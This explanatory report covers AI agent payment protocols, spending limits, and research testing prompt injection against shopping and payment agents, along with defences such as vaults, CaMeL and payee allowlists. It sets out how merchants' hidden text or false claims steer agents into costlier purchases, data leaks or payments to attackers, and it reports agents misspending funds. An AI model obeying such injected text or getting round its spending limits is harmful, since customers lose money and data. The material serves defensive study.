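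When a seller charges by usage, the agent signs a maximum and the seller's side chooses the final charge. Fireblocks' *x402 facilitator integration* notes that the protocol sets no cap below the signed maximum. An agent that signs for $5 to buy ten cents' worth of data could therefore be charged the full $5. The x402 specification leaves the buyer's budget to whoever builds the agent or its wallet.

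### What the public ledger reveals

| | Seller | Facilitator | Wallet service, if there is one | Anyone reading the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent requested | Yes | Web address and description, if the agent includes them | Not needed to sign | No |
| Both wallet addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's identity | Only if the agent reveals it | Only if the agent reveals it | Usually at least an email address | Not directly |
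| The wallet's balance and other payments | Yes, from the ledger | Yes, from the ledger | Yes | Yes |

The settlement call that Avalanche documents includes the payer's and the recipient's addresses. The payer's address doesn't name the clinic, but anyone who connects the two can read every payment the clinic has made from that address. A merchant can therefore see what a customer pays its competitors, whereas with a card it sees only its own sales to that customer.

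The ledger also makes it harder to hide the customer's ceiling from the merchant, who can look up the wallet's balance before quoting a price. If a smart contract enforces the spending limit, the merchant can often look that up too. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions*, for example, describes a public query for the amount spent so far in the current period. Using a separate wallet for each task, with only a little money in it, would reveal less, provided the owner doesn't visibly fund them all from the same address.

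### Where to enforce the limit

An owner can put a spending limit in four places:

| Where the limit is | Can a manipulated agent exceed it? |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Yes |
| The agent's own code | Yes, if it can change the code, read the key or pay by another route |
| A wallet service that holds the key | No, unless it can change the service's rules |
| A smart contract or the blockchain itself | No, unless it has the owner's key or finds a route the limit doesn't cover |

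An instruction such as "never spend more than $100" is only more text for the model to read, and hidden text on a web page can contradict it. *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) rejects giving an agent direct access to a user's private keys, because one successful prompt injection could then empty the account.

A limit in ordinary code is much better because hidden text can't directly influence it. Glama's *Lifecycle Hooks*, a copy of x402's developer documentation, describes functions that run before the software creates a payment and can enforce a spending limit. But many agents can run commands and edit files on the same computer, so a misled agent could remove the check, or bypass it by finding the key and signing payments directly. These checks can also fail when several payments arrive at once and are all compared with the same unspent budget. Researchers have found this flaw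 in x402 code.

Wallet services move both the private key and the spending limit to another company's computers. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* explains that outside limits are needed because the company's own x402 agent has no spending cap in its code, and a funded wallet "pays whatever the merchant quotes" unless the owner sets rules at Fireblocks. The service can cap each payment and each day's total, restrict recipients, and require a person to approve large amounts. According to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Coinbase's service also keeps the private keys away from the model.

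The weak point is then whoever can change the rules. Circle, the issuer of USDC, confirms each change with a code sent by email, according to its *How-to: Set spending policies*. This stops an agent that can't read the inbox, but an agent acting as a personal assistant often can, and if hidden text misled it, it could request a higher limit and enter the code itself. Coinbase requires an API key with a separate permission to modify rules, and an owner can withhold that permission from the agent. Fireblocks recommends two human approvals for every change.

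A smart contract can apply a spending limit without the owner having to rely on a company to do it. Coinbase's Spend Permissions let an agent spend up to a set amount of one token per period, for example 10 USDC a week. But they have no field for the payee, so a misled agent can send the whole allowance to a thief.

Tempo, a blockchain built for payments, can also restrict who the agent pays. In Tempo's *Account Keychain Precompile*, the owner's main key authorises a temporary key with an expiry time, an optional spending cap and a list of permitted recipients. The agent signs with the temporary key, which can't raise its own cap or authorise another key. A key without a cap can spend everything. The cap doesn't cover `transferFrom`, a function that moves tokens out of an account that has given permission, so the owner needs to leave that function off the list of permitted calls.

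Tempo's way of changing a cap has the same flaw that Dakota removed from its mandates. If the agent has spent $400 of a $500 daily limit and the owner raises the limit to $600, Tempo sets the remaining allowance to $600, so the agent can spend a total of $1,000 that day. An owner who wants a total of $600 has to enter $200, then raise the limit to $600 after the next daily period begins.

### A daily cap and an allowlist

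Suppose an agent buys about 200 ten-cent reports a day from three sellers, so it normally spends $20. Its wallet contains $3,000. The owner uses the sample limits in Circle's instructions, which are $100 per payment, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month. Hidden text then tells the agent to send the money to a thief. The outcome depends on whether the owner has also set an allowlist, a list of the only addresses the wallet may pay:

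| What the agent tries | Caps only | Caps and an allowlist of the three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| One payment of $3,000 to the thief | Rejected | Rejected |
| Five payments of $100 to the thief | All succeed | All rejected |
| A sixth payment of $100 that day | Rejected | Rejected |
| Five payments of $100 to one of the three sellers | All succeed | All succeed |

With caps alone, the thief gets $500 on each of the first four days and then reaches the weekly limit. Because the limits apply to a rolling window, the thief can take another $500 on the eighth day and the last $500 on the ninth, so the owner has nine days to notice before the wallet is emptied. With the allowlist, the thief gets nothing unless one of the three sellers is an accomplice, but the agent can still waste up to $500 a day on reports nobody needs.

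Most of the remaining risk comes from a cap 25 times the agent's normal spending. For small x402 payments, Fireblocks suggests a cap of 1 USDC or less per payment and a daily limit that matches the agent's budget. A $25 daily cap would let the agent do all its usual work and reduce the most it could lose in a day from $500 to $25. Fireblocks also advises keeping the balance small, since the agent can't spend more than the wallet holds, even if every other rule is wrong.

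Tempo's *TIP-1011* resets its spending caps at fixed intervals. If a $500 daily period ends at noon, a misled agent can spend $500 at 11:59 and another $500 at 12:00. A rolling window prevents this because it always counts spending over the previous 24 hours.

An allowlist also removes part of x402's appeal. Agents can use the protocol's directory to find sellers they have never dealt with, but a wallet with an allowlist blocks payments to those sellers until the owner adds their addresses. A reasonable compromise would be a very small spending cap for new sellers and a larger one for approved sellers, though the wallet then needs rules that can combine the two.

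Caps that count only transfers also miss permissions that let a smart contract withdraw tokens from a wallet later. Circle counts the full amount of such a permission when the wallet grants it, and advises owners to list the contracts an agent may use, because its transfer limit doesn't restrict them.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

If an agent wastes $500 using a customer's card, the customer can dispute the charge and may have refund rights. But Fireblocks warns that blockchain transfers are irreversible. The customer gets a blockchain payment back only if the recipient chooses to return it, which a thief won't do.

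Suppose customers recover half of what misled agents spend by card. If an agent misspends its full $500 limit, the customer loses $250 on average. If the agent pays from a wallet and the recipient won't return the money, the customer loses all $500, so the wallet would need a $250 limit to give the same protection. Revoking the agent's key can prevent later payments, but a transfer is final long before most owners would hear about it.

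Some services check payments before they become final. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* automatically blocks high-risk transactions and payments to recipients under US sanctions. This can stop a payment to a known criminal's address, but it is less likely to stop a payment to a new address or a purchase of the wrong item from an honest seller.

Goenka and colleagues object that x402 makes the buyer pay before receiving anything. This hardly matters for a ten-cent report, but it could for a $199 purchase. They propose holding the money in escrow, where neither side can spend it, until software verifies evidence that the seller did the work. Escrow would help the clinic if the seller never sent the report, but not if hidden text had made the agent order a report on the wrong drug, because the seller could deliver that report and the software would release the money.

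### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and Tempo released the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. Like x402, it starts from a 402 reply. Cloudflare's software for building agents supports both protocols. Mao and colleagues describe two forms of payment on Tempo. A "charge" is a single payment, much as in x402. A "session" uses escrow to pay for many small requests.

An agent buying data at a tenth of a cent per request might place $5 in escrow for the seller and then sign a voucher with each request. The agent sends the vouchers directly to the seller rather than to the blockchain, so each one takes almost no time. In the usual design of this kind of payment channel, every voucher records the new running total and the seller cashes only the last one. After 1,200 requests, the seller would collect $1.20 and the agent would get $3.80 back.

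The blockchain doesn't process individual vouchers, so its per-payment and daily caps can apply only to the $5 deposit. A misled agent could sign away all $5 within seconds, but this seller can't collect more unless the agent makes another deposit. The owner has to limit the total across sellers as well as the size of each deposit, because an agent that opened 100 such sessions would put $500 at risk.

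Sessions are better for privacy because the ledger needs to show only the deposit and the final settlement, whereas 1,200 separate transfers would reveal when the agent worked and how much data it bought each time. The seller still sees every request. MPP also supports more than one means of payment, so a customer who paid through it by card could still dispute the charge. The vouchers offer no such protection, since the seller can cash whatever the agent has signed.

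### Lobstar Wilde's $440,000 gift

Around 20 February 2026, the software engineer Nick Pash gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent's task was to turn this into $1 million. HODL FM quotes Pash as announcing, "Told him make no mistakes." Strangers then created a token named LOBSTAR after the agent, and the agent came to hold about 5% of the supply.

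On 22 February, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, mentioning an uncle with tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million tokens. *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (Whale Alert, 2026) valued them at $441,788, while *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) put the figure at roughly $250,000. Both are paper values, as there weren't enough buyers to pay anything like the full price. The recipient got about $40,000 from selling tokens.

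The transfer is recorded on the public ledger, but accounts of its cause differ. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and was off by a factor of 1,000. Pash's explanation was that a crash had erased the agent's conversation, so it forgot about tokens it already held and misjudged its balance. Both could be true. The size of the intended gift is also uncertain, because ForkLog quotes a later post by the agent that mentions "four dollars", and 4 SOL was worth far more than that. Edge & Node reports that the post-mortem ruled out prompt injection, and leaves open whether the affair was a marketing stunt.

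A cap of $500 per payment would have stopped the transfer but allowed the intended gift of 52,439 tokens, worth about $442 at Whale Alert's valuation. An allowlist would have stopped both, since the recipient was a stranger. Pash's $50,000 deposit didn't limit the loss, because other people had added tokens worth several times as much. Keeping the balance small requires someone to regularly move such windfalls out of the agent's wallet.

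Many of the caps described above would not have blocked this transfer because they cover only certain currencies. A limit of $500 a day in USDC doesn't apply to LOBSTAR. The wallet needs to refuse every token the owner hasn't listed, or set a separate cap for each token. For a thinly traded token, a cap on the number of tokens is more dependable than one in dollars, since estimates of this transfer's value ranged from $40,000 to over $440,000. A cap of 60,000 tokens per transfer would have allowed the gift.

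Nobody was attacking Lobstar Wilde, so a per-payment cap in the agent's own code would probably have been enough. The cap also wouldn't have depended on the agent's memory. A daily total kept in the model's conversation would have been lost in the crash, along with the record of the balance.

In March 2025, an intruder got into the dashboard used by the operators of aixbt, an agent that commented on cryptocurrency markets, and entered prompts that made it transfer about 55 ETH, worth around $100,000, according to the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025). A wallet service with a cap of 1 ETH a day would have been a stronger defence than code on the agent's side. It would have kept the first day's loss to about $1,800, as long as nobody could raise the cap from the same dashboard.

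## Attack tests on payment agents

A merchant can try to influence a shopping agent just by writing a product description, because the agent will read it. This doesn't require access to the operators' dashboard, which the aixbt intruder needed. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested how well this method works, mostly on AP2, whose sample code anyone can download and run.

### Basketball shoes and another customer's data

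Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published the first such test, *Whispers of Wealth*, in January. They built a shopping agent, a merchant, a payment processor and a credential provider, and ran all four on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The customer was present and always asked for a new pair of basketball shoes for outdoor use. All the customer data were synthetic. Debi and colleagues don't name the AP2 version, but Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) identify it as 0.1 in *Beyond the Mandate*.

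The study had three conditions with ten trials each:

| Condition | Result on Gemini 2.5 Flash, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No attack | The agent never put an irrelevant product first |
| Hidden instructions in a product description | The attacker's product came first in all 10 trials |
| A customer tries to get someone else's data | The agent disclosed data in 2 trials and partly attempted to in 3 more |

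In the ranking attack, a dishonest merchant controls the product text but has no access to keys, cards or payment systems. In six of the ten trials, the winning product clearly contradicted the customer's preferences, such as brand. In the other four, it was a plausible match, so the hidden text's influence was harder to distinguish from an ordinary recommendation.

The attacker in the data test is a customer who types prompts claiming to be someone else. In a typical successful attack, the agent accepted the claimed identity and fetched that person's data from the credential provider without checking again. Similar prompts failed in other trials, so whether the data stayed private depended on how the model happened to respond.

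Ten trials are enough to show that both attacks are possible, but too few to measure their success rates precisely. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and two out of ten with a rate between about 6% and 51%.

### Valid signatures on a manipulated choice

Debi and colleagues conclude that AP2 protects the execution of a purchase but not the decision that leads to it. The hidden text influences the agent while it compares products, before anyone signs. The signatures then correctly certify what the customer approved, but they do not show that a seller had rigged the comparison.

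The study measured only which product the agent ranked first, not how many customers would have approved it. In the six clear cases, a careful customer could have noticed the wrong brand on the trusted surface. The plausible cases are harder to catch, because the trusted surface shows the order the agent chose and not the better or cheaper shoes it passed over. An accurate approval screen therefore can't fully correct a manipulated ranking.

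### What spending limits stop

AP2's designers expect hidden text to mislead some agents, and rely on the mandate's constraints to limit the damage. These constraints only partly protect against the ranking attack. A $200 limit prevents the agent from buying $300 shoes, but not from buying the wrong pair at $199. A list of allowed sellers helps if the attacker's shop isn't on it.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested this in September on the unmodified sample code for version 0.2. They found that the sample agent for purchases with the customer present leaves the constraints empty, so only the customer's approval protects those purchases. The sample agent for absent customers does set a list of payees and a maximum amount. The researchers applied these two limits to manipulated purchases they had collected from 27 models:

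| What the merchant's text achieved | Cases | Result of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker's account | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| A price of $401.35 instead of $349 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price rejected all of them |
| An extra item, with the total unchanged | 597 | The ceiling accepted all of them |
| A dearer product than necessary | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

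AP2's line items constraint is meant to catch extra items, but the merchant runs that check, and in this test the merchant is the attacker. The limits that the credential provider checks worked well against theft and overcharging, but they can't show whether the customer wanted the goods.

An attacker can also interfere with the limit itself. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a customer asks for one camera for no more than $50 and plans to be away when the agent buys it. A software update has already loosened the instructions for the sub-agent that compares proposed limits with the customer's request. The merchant's catalogue then includes a claim that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no list of sellers. The trusted surface presents this as checkout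 headroom, the customer approves it, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

Every check passes, because $80 is within the signed limit. AP2 has capped the loss, but the merchant chose the cap. Aviv and colleagues want the trusted surface to display the exact maximum and reject anything above the customer's own limit. This works only if the customer enters the $50 limit on the trusted surface, because the agent could supply the wrong figure.

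A spending limit does not prevent the data leak. Verifiers check constraints when they receive a payment, but the leak happens earlier, when the agent asks the credential provider which payment methods the customer has. At that point there is no mandate and no money moves, so even a limit of zero would not stop the leak. AP2's rule against the theft of payment tokens covers tokens that a provider has already released, not a list of someone else's cards.

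Louck and colleagues repeated the leak with an honest customer and a dishonest merchant, who put an instruction in the product text for the agent to also look up a second person's payment methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in AP2's sample, looked them up in 45 of 50 trials (90%) in September 2026. The lookup returned descriptions such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers. The credential provider can prevent the leak by identifying the customer from the login session and ignoring any email address the agent supplies, so that a misled agent could still request another person's cards but wouldn't get them.

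### Tests on newer models

Google has released several newer models since Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they are not consistently harder to manipulate. Louck and colleagues tested 17 Google models, old and new, with an attack that contains no instruction. The merchant's text makes a factual claim about the products, for example that the cheaper one has been discontinued and a dearer one has replaced it. These are some of the results from September 2026:

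| Model | Cases in which it recommended the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Many AI models have learned to distrust commands in a web page, but a shopping agent can't shop without believing some of what merchants write about stock and product models. Claude Opus 5 usually treated the merchant's claim as something to verify. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar product, proposed checking with the merchant, or suggested a third option.

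Resistance to one attack does little to predict resistance to another. In 180 trials in July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro never obeyed an instruction to pay an attacker's wallet. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, never obeyed it either, but in September tests it leaked another customer's payment methods in 85% of trials and accepted a false product claim in 30%.

The wording of an attack also greatly affects how often it succeeds. Louck and colleagues rewrote their attacks over three rounds to make them more effective. The leak rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and the rate for corrupting the order rose from 14% to 34% and then 56%. A merchant who tried only one wording would probably succeed less often, but merchants can revise their product pages as often as they like.

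The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the strongest false claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat. But when the assistant fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials, and it never did so when the page lacked the sentence. The assistant apparently had protection against false claims in what the user typed but not in the pages it retrieved, which are where a shopping agent gets most of its product information.

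The manipulated order matches the shop's listing exactly, so no signature or price comparison can detect this attack. Louck and colleagues propose asking the customer for confirmation whenever the agent picks a product more expensive than the cheapest one that fits the request. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated orders they tested. They also tested 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. The rule interrupted all 16 without a stated budget and none of the 8 with one. An attacker could avoid the rule by matching the cheapest price.

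The largest test on recent models supports using payee lists. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) took 4,371 attack attempts from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes and replayed them in a simulated bank against 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Uchibeke's company makes the software that checked the payments, so it has an interest in the result, though it has published the data.

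At the three levels where the bank permitted only listed recipients, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs (0.18%) when no code checked their payments. When ordinary code checked each payment, they did so in none of 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a successful payment. Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient even without the check.

In 112 of the 140 failures, the attackers had written a fake result from the bank's verification tool into the conversation. Seven of the models treated the recipient as approved at least once after this attack. It didn't affect the code, which compares the recipient with the list and doesn't use the conversation. But the code also can't determine whether a payment to a permitted recipient is justified. At the strictest of the three levels, 79.4% of attacks on the models alone led to a payment request,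 almost always to the one approved recipient. The test didn't cover data leaks.

### Flaws that do not depend on the model

A better model would have prevented many of these failures. In July 2026, two months before the tests with Dvir and Stulman, Louck (2026) looked for flaws that no model can prevent. That study, *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, covers three platforms: CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and pays them in cryptocurrency; Fetch.ai's uAgents, a framework in which agents find each other through a directory; and the Python sample code for AP2 version 0.2.

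Louck calls an attack structural if some way of carrying it out always succeeds, whichever model the platform uses, and semantic if its chance of success depends on the model. One attack on CoralOS has a step of each kind. CoralOS accepts agent descriptions from an online marketplace without checking a signature, so an attacker who controls the marketplace can always deliver a false description. This step is structural. The next step, getting an agent that reads the description to pay the attacker, is semantic. In July 2026, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each paid the attacker in all 180 trials, GPT-4o in 68%, Llama 3.3 70B in 10%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

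Louck counts 33 structural flaws and traces them to five causes:

| Cause | CoralOS | Fetch.ai | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software trusts a registry's listings without checking their origin | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Software takes a payment destination or identity from an untrusted source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Secrets appear where outsiders may read them, such as in logs | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Software checks a condition and acts on it in two separate steps | 2 | 1 | 6 |
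| Software doesn't properly limit what a caller may do | 5 | 2 | 6 |

These add up to 32. The remaining one is an attack that combines three of the CoralOS flaws to plant a false description, take over an agent's session and redirect its payment. Louck ran the whole attack but did not move any money. The study's sixth cause, text that manipulates a model, is semantic. Its only example is the false marketplace description, already counted in the first row.

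Louck reports a 100% success rate for structural attacks in live tests, but tested only one of the 14 AP2 flaws this way. Louck identified the other 13 by analysing the code, which is good evidence that the errors exist but doesn't show what an attacker could gain from each in a real shop. Aviv and colleagues found a month later that there was no complete public AP2 deployment to attack.

The data leak combines both kinds of attack. It works only if the merchant's text misleads the model, so the success rate varies by model. It also requires the credential provider to accept a customer's email address from the agent, and Louck lists that misplaced trust among AP2's structural flaws.

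### Errors in the samples and gaps in the specification

The 14 AP2 flaws differ in how far they could spread to other software:

- **Three are only in the Python sample.** It lets anyone who can reach the merchant's server use its checkout functions, skips a certificate check if the list of trusted authorities is missing, and issues payment credentials without checking who is asking. Google's sample in another programming language, Go, gets all three right.
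- **Eight are in both samples or in code they share.** For example, the code doesn't check whether someone has revoked a token, and its debug logs expose signed mandates. Selective disclosure is of little use if the hidden fields end up in a log.
- **Three are gaps in the specification.** AP2 doesn't require a provider to tie the email address to the logged-in customer, doesn't require verifiers to check that a single-use value is fresh, and doesn't enforce limits on the payee.

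Louck argues that the last two groups, 11 flaws in all, persist regardless of implementation. This seems too strong for the eight coding errors, because a company that wrote its own software from the specification could avoid them. Companies that start from the sample code, as many developers do, would inherit them. The three gaps are more serious, because software can follow every rule in AP2 and still have them.

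### Paying twice with one token

One of the errors in both samples allows a double payment. When a merchant's program receives a payment token, it does the following:

1. It reads a file to see whether anyone has used the token.
2. If not, it carries out the payment.
3. It marks the token as used.

A busy shop runs several copies of the program at once. If two copies receive the same token and both finish step 1 before either reaches step 3, both find the token unused and both carry out a payment. Louck reproduced the token file and tried this 200 times under each of four conditions:

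| Copies running | Timing | Time between check and marking | Double payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Two requests at once | Not varied | 0% |
| Two | Natural variation | 0.1 milliseconds | 30% |
| Two | Natural variation | 2 milliseconds | 57% |
| Two | Both start at the same instant | Not varied | 100% |

The 100% figure applies to an attacker who can time the requests exactly. With a 30% success rate, an attacker who lacks that control but can try repeatedly would still soon succeed.

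A real shop could be more exposed than the reproduction, because step 2 would normally involve a request to a payment company over the internet, which takes much longer than 2 milliseconds. A single copy of the sample code is safe only because it doesn't switch to another request between steps 1 and 3. If a developer adds a network request and lets the program handle other customers while it waits, the same error could occur with just one copy.

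The amount lost depends on the token. Stripe deactivates a Shared Payment Token once the seller has collected the maximum, so a second full charge would fail even if the shop's program had approved it. The shop can fix the flaw in its own code by checking the token and marking it as used in a single step, as in Lan and colleagues' consume-once check.

### An external filter and its gaps

Louck proposes PCAT, a separate program that inspects and filters web traffic between agents and commerce services. It can reject registry entries without a valid signature, confirm that a wallet belongs to the party that claims it, block forged requests from other websites, and allow only approved callers to use sensitive functions such as completing a checkout. It also checks and deducts payments in a single step.

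In tests with the attacks it was built for, PCAT reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 0% for four of the five causes. For secrets exposed in web addresses, it can only issue a warning, because the platform has to move them. PCAT eliminated the double payments, including in 200 trials with four copies of the filter sharing one record of used tokens. It blocked none of 10,000 harmless requests. Checking a signature took about 0.2 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

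Those results cover only attacks that pass through the filter. Fourteen of the 33 flaws are elsewhere, for example in files, logs or a program's internal logic. Six of these are in AP2, including two of the three gaps in the specification. The signature check requires registries to start signing their entries. The wallet check needs a service that can look up identities. Without one, PCAT records a suspicious payment destination but lets the payment through. PCAT isn't designed to stop text that misleads a model.

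A single filter for all of an agent's traffic would also reduce privacy in the same way as a shared consume-once verifier, since it could read both the order and the payment details. Separate filters would avoid this, but each would have access to only part of an attack.

### Responses from the maintainers

Louck reported the flaws to all three projects on 6 July 2026 and set 4 October for publishing the full details. Google's reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities declined the AP2 reports because of their tier in the programme, so Louck filed three security advisories on GitHub. The refusal to pay a reward doesn't mean Google disputes the flaws. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not replied by late July, although CoralOS version 1.4.0 had fixed one of its flaws, a race condition in its budget check.

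Google accepted a separate report of the credential leak. According to Louck and colleagues, it classed the leak as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but in September the attack still worked on the current sample code. Google was still reviewing the reports on false product claims. A credential provider can prevent the leak by refusing to look up the wrong customer. To address the false product claims, Google would have to decide whether a protocol for approving payments should also be responsible for how an agent chooses what to buy.

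## Keeping payment data from the language model inside the agent

AP2 and ACP divide the work of a purchase among several companies, but the shopping agent is often one program that both reads strangers' text and handles the customer's data. Developers can divide that program too, so that the language model reading web pages has neither the card number nor the power to pay.

### Placeholders and credential vaults

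In the simplest design, the model never receives the card number. It uses a placeholder such as "default card":

1. The customer stores the card in a vault, a program whose contents the model can't read, and lists the shops where the agent may use it.
2. At checkout, the model writes "default card" in the card field.
3. Ordinary code checks whether the page belongs to a listed shop.
4. If it does, the code replaces the placeholder with the real number. If not, it refuses.

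Browser Use, a toolkit for building agents that operate a browser, handles passwords in much the same way. *AOHP* (2026), a design for running agents at the level of a device's operating system, also covers home addresses. Its placeholders identify the type of data, such as an address, without revealing the data itself to the model. When the agent needs to compare or reformat the address, trusted code does so and returns another placeholder if the result is still sensitive.

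Placeholders stop some leaks completely and others not at all:

| What a misled agent might do | Does the placeholder stop it? |
|---|---|
| Paste the card number into a search box or a chat | Yes, because the model doesn't have it |
| Enter the card at a fraudulent shop | Yes, if the shop isn't on the list |
| Enter the card in a public review form at a listed shop | Only if the code checks the field as well as the site |
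| Read the number back from the checkout form | Only if the code blocks the agent's view of the form |
| Buy the wrong item at a listed shop | No |
| Reveal what the customer is buying and why | No |

The review form is a risk because some tools check only which site the agent is on. Browser Use, for example, ties a secret to a hostname, which covers every page on that site and its subdomains. The model can also easily read the number back. Browser Use warns that a value typed into a visible field reaches the model in screenshots, and that a script can copy it from the field.

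The password manager 1Password's integration with Anthropic's Claude closes this second gap for logins. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the login, and resumes only after the site has received it. The customer approves which items to release, and the approval expires when the agent's session ends. A checkout is harder to protect this way because the card number can stay on the page while the agent chooses a delivery option.

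Agents that call other companies' services directly can use a vault too. The model names the service to call, and trusted code adds the secret key to the outgoing request. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a vault of this kind, made by their own company, Corvic AI, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). A request to GitHub succeeded although the agent's code never had the key. The vault also didn't send the key to three unrelated websites that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 security checks passed, which is encouraging, but 16 is a small sample.

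Kenney and colleagues also scored the remaining risks out of 25. They judged that the vault cuts the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk from an overly powerful key only from 20 to 15. A misled agent can still ask the vault to carry out any action the key permits. Similarly, a placeholder wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's Operator from buying eggs with the card Fowler had saved at Instacart.

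### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, limits how untrusted text can affect what the agent does. It develops a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent between two models. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, it works like this:

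1. The first model, the planner, reads only the customer's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls tools such as "read file" and "send money".
3. When the program needs a fact from a document, the interpreter gives the document to a second model, the reader, which can't call any tools. The interpreter stores the reader's answer without showing it to the planner.
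4. The interpreter records where every value came from. Before each tool call, it compares these records with a security policy.

Hidden text in a document can make the reader give a wrong answer, but it can't add a step to the program. The design also helps privacy because the company that runs the planner never receives the customer's documents. The reader's task is easier than the planner's, so the reader could be a small model on the customer's own device.

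### An invoice with a false account number

Suppose a customer asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called december.txt. The planner might write this program:

```
bill    = read_file("december.txt")
account = reader("Which account should be paid?", bill)
amount  = reader("How much is due?", bill)
send_money(account, amount)
```

A thief has replaced the company's account number in the bill with another. The planner's program still has exactly the steps the customer wanted, and the reader correctly extracts the false number from the bill. If the interpreter simply ran the program, the thief would get the money. Willison's original two-model design had this weakness.

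To address this, CaMeL's interpreter records that the file name came from the customer, and that the account and the amount came from a document an outsider may have written. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which builds a similar agent, lists a payment policy that requires the recipient to be trusted. The account number isn't trusted, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the customer.

But a genuine bill would produce the same records, because its account number also comes from an outsider's document. The interpreter can't distinguish a true number from a false one. The thief therefore gets paid if the policy lets the agent pay account numbers taken from invoices, but forbidding this means the agent needs help to pay any new company from its invoice.

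One solution is to take the account number from a trusted record instead. *Trident* (2026), a successor to CaMeL, uses the example of a caterer's invoice that an attacker has altered. The invoice can determine which of three known vendors to pay, but the account number has to come from that vendor's record on file. No trusted record contains the amount, so it comes from the invoice, and the policy caps it at $5,000. If the attacker changes a $1,200 bill to $5,000, the customer overpays by $3,800, but the money goes to the real caterer, who can return it.

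A plain list of permitted accounts is cruder than CaMeL. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a test in which a customer wants to pay a new landlord whose account number is also the one the attacker uses in other tests. The list blocked the payment because the number wasn't on it. CaMeL could handle both cases because its records would show whether the number came from the customer or from a document.

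When there is no record on file for a company, the only option left is to ask the customer. Showing just the account number doesn't help much, because few people know their electricity company's account number. The customer needs to see that the number came from the invoice, and to check it against an earlier bill or the company's website.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency. Its banking part combines 16 customer tasks with 9 attacks, which gives 144 cases. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran several defences on these cases with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI:

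| Defence | Successful attacks | Customer tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 83.3% |
| Progent, a model that writes and updates access rules | 9.7% | 72.2% |
| CaMeL with its policies enforced | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| Kairos | 0.0% | 82.6% |

CaMeL reduced the number of successful attacks from 62 to zero, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks from 120 to 52. Nobody was available to approve blocked payments in these tests, so CaMeL would probably complete more tasks if a customer could approve them. Kairos, the defence that Hempel and colleagues designed, barely reduced the number of completed tasks, for reasons explained below.

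*Trident* reports similar results for the whole benchmark. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, CaMeL completed 42.3% of tasks, compared with 82.5% for an undefended agent. It stopped every attack, while 34.1% succeeded against the undefended agent. CaMeL cost nearly three times as much per task, but still only about three cents.

The security gain is smaller with models that already resist the benchmark's attacks without a defence. In *Trident*'s test, no attack worked on an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5, so CaMeL had none to prevent, but it reduced the share of tasks completed from 86.6% to 46.4%. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, resisted all 20 banking attacks in its sample. Adding a strict list of payees therefore prevented no further attacks, and it reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

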